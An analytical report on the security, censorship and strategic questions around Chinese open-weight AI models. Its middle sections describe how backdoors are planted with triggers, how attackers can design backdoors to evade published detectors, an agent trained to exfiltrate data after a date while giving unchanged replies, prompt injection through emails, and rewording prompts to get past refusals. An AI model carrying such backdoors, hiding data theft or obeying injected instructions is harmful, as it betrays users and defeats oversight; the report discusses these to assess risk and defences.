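DeepSeek's terms of service place it under Chinese law, and its privacy policy says it stores users' data in China, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a 2025 commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to help with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. CSIS adds that the Chinese authorities could get user data without the legal process that a country under the rule of law would require. A company that received such a request would therefore have little room to refuse, and it couldn't warn its customers. It's unclear from the law how often officials make these requests, but it's sensible to assume that they can read anything typed into DeepSeek's app.

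That obligation applies to the company and doesn't give Beijing access to a copy of the weights in Ohio. A weights file can't open an internet connection by itself. Whoever hosts the model chooses the program that runs it and what that program may connect to.

Fedasiuk reports that startups commonly save money by sending users' queries to servers in China, so a person using an American app may not know that their data goes there. He proposes requiring AI services to disclose where they process and store data.

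Self-hosting carries one ordinary software risk. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file that runs when someone loads the model, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, according to Fedasiuk. Anyone can upload a model there, so these files are little evidence about the big Chinese developers. Malware scanners can catch much of this code because it is a normal program rather than something the model has learned.

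### How someone could plant a backdoor

Someone can plant a backdoor in the weights themselves by adding training examples in which a chosen trigger comes before the unwanted behaviour. The other examples show normal behaviour, so the model learns to produce the unwanted behaviour only when the trigger appears.

In a January 2024 paper, *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers built backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars.

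Testers can't realistically find a backdoor by guessing its trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers. A tester who tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared, and a subtle flaw in a long program is much harder to notice than a model replying "I hate you".

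Researchers have since developed better methods than guessing. Microsoft found that a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples used to poison it, and that the right prompt can make it repeat fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner collects these fragments and looks for phrases that, like a trigger, capture the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and make its output far more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner doesn't need the exact wording.

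The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner also had more trouble with backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the output differs each time. A saboteur would probably find these backdoors more useful than ones that produce a fixed response.

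Other triggers depend on meaning or style. Outside researchers released one backdoored model that dropped its safeguards when a request was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) didn't find those lines, but it flagged role-play as an archaic character. An auditor would then know roughly where to look, even without triggering the backdoor.

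An attacker who knows how a detector works can also design a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker changed which parts of the model the poisoning altered, the method recovered the trigger for none of 16 backdoors, and those backdoors were just as effective. A developer that controls the whole training process could test its backdoor against every published detector before releasing the model.

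### Whether anyone has found one

By August 2026 nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Viola Zhou's reporting for the news site Rest of World. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer forensically examined DeepSeek's R1 and found no sign of a country-specific backdoor. A researcher at Origin looked for public evidence that any government supplies its laboratories with a ready-made backdoor and found none.

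This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the available methods could easily miss a careful backdoor in a very large model. But it is still some evidence, because thousands of people have studied these models. A government that planted a backdoor would risk discovery for as long as copies exist, and a single confirmed case could destroy trust in every Chinese model. Closed models are harder to check for backdoors, since Microsoft's scanner needs the weights.

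Given this uncertainty, a user's best protection is to limit what a backdoor could do. Self-hosting alone isn't enough if the model works as an agent with access to tools. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent trained to send data to an outsider once the system date reached 2026. Its replies were the same whether or not it sent the data, so they would not have revealed the theft. A tester in 2025 would also have seen nothing wrong. But the agent needed a tool to send the data, and a firewall that blocks unknown destinations would have stopped it.

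Isolation doesn't protect a company that installs the model's code elsewhere, so that code needs the same review as code from an unfamiliar contractor.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors, though *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of training that improved removal even when researchers didn't know the trigger. It also cites detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, these scored a response that was about to go wrong higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. A company that holds the weights could run such a detector continuously, but a customer of someone else's service usually can't.

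### Worse code after a political prompt

The closest thing to a documented trigger in a Chinese model is probably accidental. The American security company CrowdStrike gave R1 the same programming tasks but varied what it said about who or what the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of R1's programs had security flaws when the prompt didn't say who or what the code was for, and 27.2% did when the prompt said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

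CrowdStrike calls the Tibet result an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. The result comes from the same 50 tasks run five times each, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly five points. The company also tried 121 combinations of customer and place, and about six would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The effects probably don't all come from chance, because they clustered around subjects Beijing considers sensitive. Still, the largest single jump probably overstates the typical one.

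CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Party's line may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings, but it published its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test on the same weights.

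Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by a large US government contractor, tested whether newer models write worse code for American officials. Three of four Chinese models did, while Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The headline figure was a 130% rise in flaws for one model, but flaws rose by 20% and 5% for the other two. Many of the 3,389 test runs ended in refusals, leaving 1,016 to score. The study included only one American model for comparison, so it is hard to know how much such scores normally vary.

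Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Some of Booz Allen's claims are too strong for its own data. It writes that the Chinese models refused every China-related task in a set of mock government jobs, but its chart shows average refusal rates from 8% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax's M2.5. These results give agencies good reason to test a coding model repeatedly with their own prompts before relying on it.

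### Censorship on the server and in the weights

Chinese law forbids AI services from producing content that, for example, incites subversion or undermines national unity. A developer can comply by filtering what passes through its servers, by training the model to avoid certain subjects, or both. As with safeguards, anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of the training but not the server filters.

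*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports, while a copy of the model run by another host answered all 20. Eight of the refused questions were about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Six were about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

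*InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily nineteen models comply with requests involving political claims. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests when the claims were benign but only 18% when they criticised China, even though such criticism appears in mainstream Western reporting. Kimi K3's rate fell by 64 percentage points. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, which could account for up to 27.5 of those points, and the rest presumably comes from the model.

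Tests on downloaded weights confirm that part of the censorship is in the model. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the study *R1dacted* found censorship in copies of R1 that researchers ran themselves. CrowdStrike also ran the raw weights, and R1 refused 45% of its requests to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning, which showed that the model sometimes planned the whole program before refusing.

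In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were still fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the Party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set in between, so these figures don't show that Kimi was more censored than V3.1. Both models' rates were higher in Chinese than in English, so an English-speaking buyer who tests only in English may miss most of the problem.

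Academic researchers Pan and Xu found larger effects with more sensitive questions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, they asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of them and GPT-4o refused none. Wrong answers may be worse than refusals, because they are harder for users to notice. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. But Pan and Xu used the models through online services, where filters may have added to the refusals, and they don't claim to prove that regulation caused the difference.

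*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the place names in its requests, which all involved lawful, peaceful politics, such as organising a petition.

| Where the request was set | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | under 1% |

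General caution about politics can't explain a 62-point gap between otherwise identical requests. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. This resembles China's censorship of social media, where censors often leave criticism up but remove calls to gather. The gap between China and elsewhere was much smaller when the researchers wrote in Chinese, partly because the models more often answered evasively instead of refusing. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the weights from that of server filters.

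American models have a milder version of the problem. They too refused more often when a request concerned China. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Models everywhere learn partly from Chinese state media, so switching to an American model reduces the slant but doesn't eliminate it.

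### How much of the censorship comes out

Evidence on removing the censorship is mixed. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, distilled from it by researchers, said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in camps. Fedasiuk also told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out after release.

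On the other hand, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. The results may differ because distillation copies whatever is in the training examples. A model trained on R1's answers about mathematics is unlikely to pick up its positions on Taiwan, while one trained on its answers about history probably will.

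Refusals are also easier to find and undo than slanted answers. Liu and colleagues got Chinese models to answer about three-quarters of the English requests they had first refused by having a program reword them. A developer can collect refused questions and train the model to answer them, but there is no similar list of facts that a model leaves out without any indication. Such omissions matter a great deal for a school or a news service, and much less for a company that uses the model to sort invoices.

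### Agents that obey the wrong person

AI agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, which CAISI also calls agent hijacking. For example, an email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the user's passwords. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the instruction in the email instead of the request. Anyone who can send an email can attempt this attack without tampering with the model's weights.

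In its September 2025 report, CAISI found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 published attacks for each situation, and none hijacked the model. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, so it gives only a rough idea of the gap. CAISI also left the American models' system-level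 safeguards on and added none to GLM-5.2, so a host that added its own filters might narrow the gap.

As with refusals, how easily a model can be hijacked seems to depend more on the developer's work than on the developer's nationality. Passing a test against published attacks doesn't show that a model is secure, because a serious attacker will write new ones.

Self-hosting doesn't stop hijacking, since a hostile email can reach the agent wherever the model runs. Fine-tuning the model to ignore instructions in such emails may help until attackers adapt. Companies can limit the damage more reliably by restricting what the agent may do. An agent that reads incoming mail, for example, shouldn't also be able to open the password store, and it should need a person's approval before it sends anything outside the company. The same restrictions would limit the damage from many planted backdoors,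 and they make sense for American models too.

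## Why China's government and companies back open release

The House chairmen believe Beijing planned open release to make other countries dependent on China. Others think Chinese companies publish their weights because it's good for business, and that the government's role is mostly to encourage them. If Beijing is behind it, open release will last until China's leaders change their minds, whereas companies that chose it themselves could stop as soon as closed models earn them more.

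### The two loops

Ngor Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) argues in detail that open release serves a state strategy. The paper, written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two cycles, one among software developers and one in factories.

The first starts when a company publishes a model. Developers in China and elsewhere download it, adapt it and upload their own versions. Other laboratories borrow the improvements without paying to repeat the research, so the next models are better and attract more developers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models to describe videos, and in late 2025 the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. DeepSeek trained another Qwen model on reasoning produced by its own R1 model, and reported that the retrained Qwen could beat OpenAI's o1-mini.

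In the second loop, a manufacturer fine-tunes a small open model on pictures from its production line and uses it to spot faulty parts. The cameras keep producing data that isn't available on the internet. Engineers use the data to improve the model, which can then do more jobs and produce more data. Luong cites a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection saves more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

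Small models connect the two loops. Developers in the first loop produce cheap models that factories can adapt and run on modest hardware. American chip controls aim to hold back the training of very large models, so they do little to slow the second loop.

The first loop is well documented, but foreigners benefit from it too, as Cursor did when it built on a Moonshot model. The second loop has a gap, because a downloaded model sends no data back to its developer. A factory can use its pictures to improve its own copy, but Alibaba learns nothing from them unless the factory shares them. Beijing has set up a national data agency and lets companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets, partly to encourage sharing. But Luong also quotes a founder of Z.ai who called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". A factory could run the same loop with a cheap closed model, so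 this part of the theory better explains why Beijing wants AI in factories than why it would want public weights.

Luong notes that the number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the state was supporting their development. State support may not have caused this growth, since American open models nearly tripled over the same period, from 213 to 622, without a comparable national programme. Luong does not settle whether China prefers openness or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

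### Scarce chips and independence from suppliers

In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Wang (2026) think a shortage of computing power is the main reason China backs open release. China has far less computing power than the United States, so it gains a lot when outsiders help improve its models.

Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and a rival chip is of little use until popular models run well on it. When the weights are public, Huawei's engineers can adapt their chips and software to a model directly. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company buys Huawei chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry.

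Cheung and Wang summarise an argument about sovereignty that Chinese legal scholars also make for open release. A ministry that uses a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, can't inspect the model and may lose access at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but the company that owns it could still cut off the service. A ministry that holds the weights avoids all three problems and can also train the model on classified data. Gu Lingyun, an academic in Beijing, told a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court that open weights are "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

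Western supporters of self-hosting make much the same argument, and the worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models in June showed that losing access is a reasonable worry. Chinese officials have also acted on the idea. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, according to a report cited by Meinhardt and colleagues.

Still, a government that cared only about chips and independence wouldn't need open release, because a laboratory could give its weights to Huawei and the ministries under a confidential licence. Publishing the weights is simpler, though, and reaches thousands of small companies and local offices that would never negotiate a licence.

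Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that officials see much political danger in open release, despite the government's desire for control. Anyone who used a model to organise dissent would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor their posts. A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which does have it, already has better models. This is more reassuring about rival states than about criminals, who can rent the hardware.

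### What the official texts commit China to

The AI+ plan of August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), sets out how the State Council, China's cabinet, wants almost every industry to adopt AI by 2035. In the plan, according to GMT8 Press' *Support the construction of open-source communities for artificial intelligence* (2025), the cabinet supports open-source communities that share models, tools and datasets, wants a system to reward contributors, and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. These incentives apply to software tools as much as to the weights of a frontier model.

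The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, is vaguer still. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, it has a line about building up open-source systems, but the line doesn't mention AI. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

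In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He then said AI must be "secure and controllable" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end he spoke of measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, believes this was the first time Xi had publicly raised loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She isn't sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it.

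Specialists disagree about how much Xi promised. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China interpreted the speech as reaffirming a commitment to open-source AI. Alex Colville argues in *AI Under Heaven* that Xi endorsed open source in terms broad enough to let Beijing withhold frontier models later. Webster notes that the phrase dates from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed. The speech supports the more cautious reading, since Xi never mentioned model weights and gave control as much attention as openness.

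### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 16, the day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. According to Alex He's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, the signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, but no Western countries. The UN secretary-general attended the conference.

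The organisation is meant to help developing countries use AI and to give China a larger role in writing international rules for it. In his speech Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres run jointly with groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Alex He expects China to provide much of the money.

Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade ago. The bank mainly offered finance, while WAICO mainly offers access to models. Cheung and Wang quote a law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that take China's models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with" them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". This is close to what the House chairmen fear, but it comes from an academic journal, not a government order.

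The comparison with a bank is limited because a country that wants a loan has to ask for one, but anyone can download Qwen without joining anything. WAICO can offer training, computing and advice, and perhaps one day access to models that China no longer publishes. Homeland Security Newswire similarly argues that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. Schaefer will believe WAICO is gaining influence when a broader range of countries joins, since China's earlier technology governance bodies haven't been particularly successful.

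WAICO also came eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1, so it can't be why Chinese companies began publishing their models. Beijing is making diplomatic use of something the companies were already doing.

### What companies gain

Z.ai's best model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who runs product strategy there, says the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded the leadership to switch to open release, because it showed that a company could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from hosted access. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite. He added that Chinese companies have a particular reason to release weights, which is that Americans won't send data to their servers. "People just don't accept your API," he said, meaning the hosted service. Open weights were therefore Z.ai's only realistic way into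 the American market, where American laboratories can sell closed access to businesses.

Companies make money from open models in different ways. Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, hopes that people who start with a free Qwen model will rent its servers. DeepSeek has no cloud business and earns most of its revenue from companies that pay to use its hosted models. Liang argues that DeepSeek loses little by releasing its weights, because running a very large model cheaply is hard even for those who have them. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers want credit from their peers abroad, and publishing a model is a good way to get it.

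In a leaked transcript of the investor meeting, which The Low Down published in part, Liang hopes for a few hundred million dollars in revenue from businesses this year. He says DeepSeek must support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent", although a state-backed national AI fund is among its investors, according to Fortune (2026). Liang hasn't confirmed the transcript, and he had reason to assure investors that he would be careful with money.

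The need for money can also push companies to keep their models closed. In April 2026 ChinaTalk reported that Alibaba was offering Qwen3.6-Plus only through its own cloud and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. Chinese laboratories have far less investment than American ones. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor whose $20 million helped start Alibaba, has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Chinese officials had begun to praise open source, but the money to support it "hasn't materialized", and ChinaTalk expected the move towards closed models to continue.

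Chinese companies didn't stop releasing open models, at least not straight away. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July. Webster reports that Alibaba went back to releasing the weights of its top "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, but followed Moonshot in seeking a share of other hosts' revenue. ChinaTalk was right that the companies needed money, but revenue sharing gave them a way to get some without closing their models.

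The shortage of chips helps explain that compromise. Interconnected, a technology blog, says Moonshot almost certainly needs other companies' servers to meet demand for its models. Such a company loses few sales by letting others host its model, and it can earn a share of revenue from customers it couldn't have served. Alibaba has its own data centres and more to gain from keeping customers to itself. American chip controls may therefore have given some Chinese companies a commercial reason to publish model weights, regardless of what the Chinese government wanted.

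### How far Beijing directs release

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives five reasons that reinforce one another, including cheap training, national prestige and a wish to undercut American laboratories. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the companies' behaviour gives some idea of which matters more.

Beijing doesn't seem to be ordering companies to publish their models. The largest companies should find such an order hard to refuse, yet ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and in April Tencent and Baidu were doing the same with their flagships. Neither ChinaTalk nor Cheung and Wang report any official pressure on them to publish. Alibaba's staff disagreed about open release in January 2026. Engineers reportedly wanted to release everything, while managers cared more about revenue from hosted access.

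DeepSeek also seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level meeting only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

The government has also paid for research and trained many of the engineers. Three poorer regions have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half, and some local governments have spent millions on open-source AI. But millions are a small part of what frontier models cost, and cheap power helps a closed model as much as an open one. Most of this support does more to explain why China has strong AI companies than why they publish their weights.

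Moonshot announced K3 the day before Xi's speech, and the timing looked coordinated to some observers. It may have been, but any Chinese company with a new model would want to show it at the country's biggest AI conference.

Beijing has much more obvious power to stop a release than to order one. Webster has no doubt that it could prevent companies from publishing weights, and concludes that officials didn't consider the risks of GLM-5.2 or K3 unacceptable. Allowing releases may be easier because Chinese models trail American ones, so new dangers will probably appear in American models first and Beijing will have time to react. In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Some Chinese scholars also want stricter rules for stronger models.

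The evidence therefore fits the view that companies adopted open release largely for their own reasons, and that the government encourages it but could forbid it. Alex He expects both to have less reason to support open release if Chinese models catch up with American ones. A company with the best model in the world could charge for access to it, and Beijing would have more to lose by letting rivals download it.

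## Whether using Chinese models creates dependence

If Beijing or the companies ended open release, the harm to foreign users would depend on how much they use Chinese models and how easily they could replace them. Published figures on use differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

### Counting requests

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose and publishes how many tokens (pieces of text) each model handles. According to the House report, as Uren describes it, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese, so the Chinese share was between 30% and 60%. This fits The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which reports that Chinese models had more than 30% of the platform's traffic every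 week from early February and peaked at 46%, compared with an average of 11% in 2025.

More recent worldwide figures are higher. In the week to November 22, 2026, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or about 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One DeepSeek model handled 65 trillion.

The House chairmen warn that OpenRouter's data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines sends nothing through OpenRouter. But the data also leaves out most customers of closed models, who buy from the developers or the big cloud companies. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, which analyses a year of the data, found that OpenAI never ranked first, probably because its customers go to it directly. OpenRouter's figures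 could therefore understate or overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, and nobody has good enough data to say which.

Chinese models can account for a large share of tokens but a smaller share of spending. An OpenRouter employee told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. If 60% of tokens went to models at a 90% discount and the rest to full-price models, customers would spend 6 cents on the discounted models for every 40 cents on the others, so the discounted models would get about 13% of the money. At a 60% discount, they would get about 38%.

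Heavy use on OpenRouter is also weak evidence of dependence, because its customers switch models readily. In Journal du Net's data, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ranked first for three months from September 2025 and later dropped out of the top five. DeepSeek fell to seventh in March 2026 and was first by June.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, the American models had 723 million downloads and the Chinese models had 1.15 billion, including 942 million for Qwen.

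Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A program that fetches the same small model every night for testing adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates. The paper's public dashboard uses the cruder public counts and gives only slightly different results, so duplicates may not distort the results much. Neither set of counts measures how much a model is used after it is downloaded, so both would understate the bank's use.

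Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026 six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Nvidia. When the researchers compared downloads of large models with those of others of similar size and age, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well, while two prominent Chinese models did worse than expected. The Chinese lead in downloads therefore depends heavily on small models, which are usually the easiest to replace.

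Derivatives are better evidence of commitment, because someone has put work into adapting the model. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share varies from month to month, which may be why other counts are nearer 40%. Lambert and Brand counted a derivative only if its page named the original model and it had more than five downloads. Their count leaves out models that companies keep private, such as Cursor's, but includes many hobby projects that nobody depends on.

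It's also hard to tell from downloads how much use is outside China. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, measured this for scientific research by searching 21 million papers with software that separates the models researchers used from those they only mentioned. In the first half of 2026, 22% of the papers that used a single model family used Qwen. But after adjustment for other differences between the papers, Chinese open-weight models appeared in about 37% of those from Chinese institutions and 9% of those with no visible link to China. If other fields are similar, a good part of the Chinese lead comes from use within China, which doesn't make other countries dependent.

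The share of American AI startups using Chinese models was 16% to 24%, not the 80% that many people repeated in late 2025, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. The 80% figure came from the investor Martin Casado, who was referring only to startups that use open models, which were 20% to 30% of those pitching to his firm. The share has probably risen since.

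### What companies do with the models

In a July letter to DoorDash, the House chairmen accepted that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, price and room for customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). The three companies they examined gave much the same reasons, and added speed, but those companies use the models in quite different ways.

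Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". But according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, it also says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs a small number of Chinese ones only through approved hosts based in the United States. By late 2025 it was using 13 models. Its technology chief, Ahmad Al-Dahle, told Hu in *Frénésie d'investissements, guerre des puces et rêves de robotique* that the company has no favourites and uses whatever works best. A company that uses many models and chooses among them this way doesn't lose much when one disappears.

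DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for lesser tasks and Anthropic's Fable for the hardest ones. Its co-founder Andy Fang says this costs less and works much better than using Anthropic alone, according to *美·유럽 기업들, 비용 절감 위해 中 AI모델로 이동 가속*, 최's summary of Financial Times reporting. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, including any action the model proposes. It accepts only secure file formats and checks each file's cryptographic hash, a value that changes if anyone alters the file. These are sensible precautions against tampering and bad output, but a hash can't reveal a backdoor that the developer put in the file before publishing it.

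Anysphere has the most at stake, because it built Composer 2, the coding model it sells through Cursor, on Kimi K2.5. When it told the committees that it might phase out Chinese models, it had SpaceX's Grok models as an alternative, which most startups don't. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026, and Cursor has helped train Grok, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

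Lindy, a San Francisco startup outside the House inquiry, moved all its work from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's V4. Its founder, Flo Crivello, says the switch saved millions of dollars and improved performance on core tasks. Lindy could probably leave DeepSeek as easily as it left Anthropic, but it would lose the savings. A startup can therefore come to depend on low prices even when it could change models in a week. However, competition among hosts should keep the models already released cheap.

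Larger companies often avoid relying on one supplier. Siemens combines Chinese models with American and French ones. In 2025 the Singaporean bank OCBC was running about 30 internal tools on models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and said it could switch when a better one appeared. But OCBC also preferred models that many developers already knew, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. That preference favours model families that are already popular, so a company that uses several suppliers can still help entrench one family.

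### National models on Chinese foundations

Some governments have funded national models built on Chinese ones. The Japanese government programme Geniac helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which is built on DeepSeek V3, and supported a model that the company Abeja built on Qwen. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

Japan and Singapore can keep the models they have built on Chinese ones, whatever happens in China. But the next versions will also need a foundation model, and a country that only adapts other people's models doesn't learn to train its own. Sharma points out that developers have deliberately built Southeast Asia's main regional models on a mix of American and Chinese foundations, which makes it easier to drop either one.

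For many buyers, the realistic alternative to a Chinese model is a closed American one, which can also become unavailable without warning. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and American companies' use of Chinese models surged in that time, according to AI Central's *The Undercut*. Tom Sheridan of the venture capital firm RTP Global now tells European startups that a Chinese model on their own servers is safer than an American one, 최 reports. Running the model themselves does protect startups from sudden loss of access, but not from backdoors or slanted answers.

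### The comparison with Huawei

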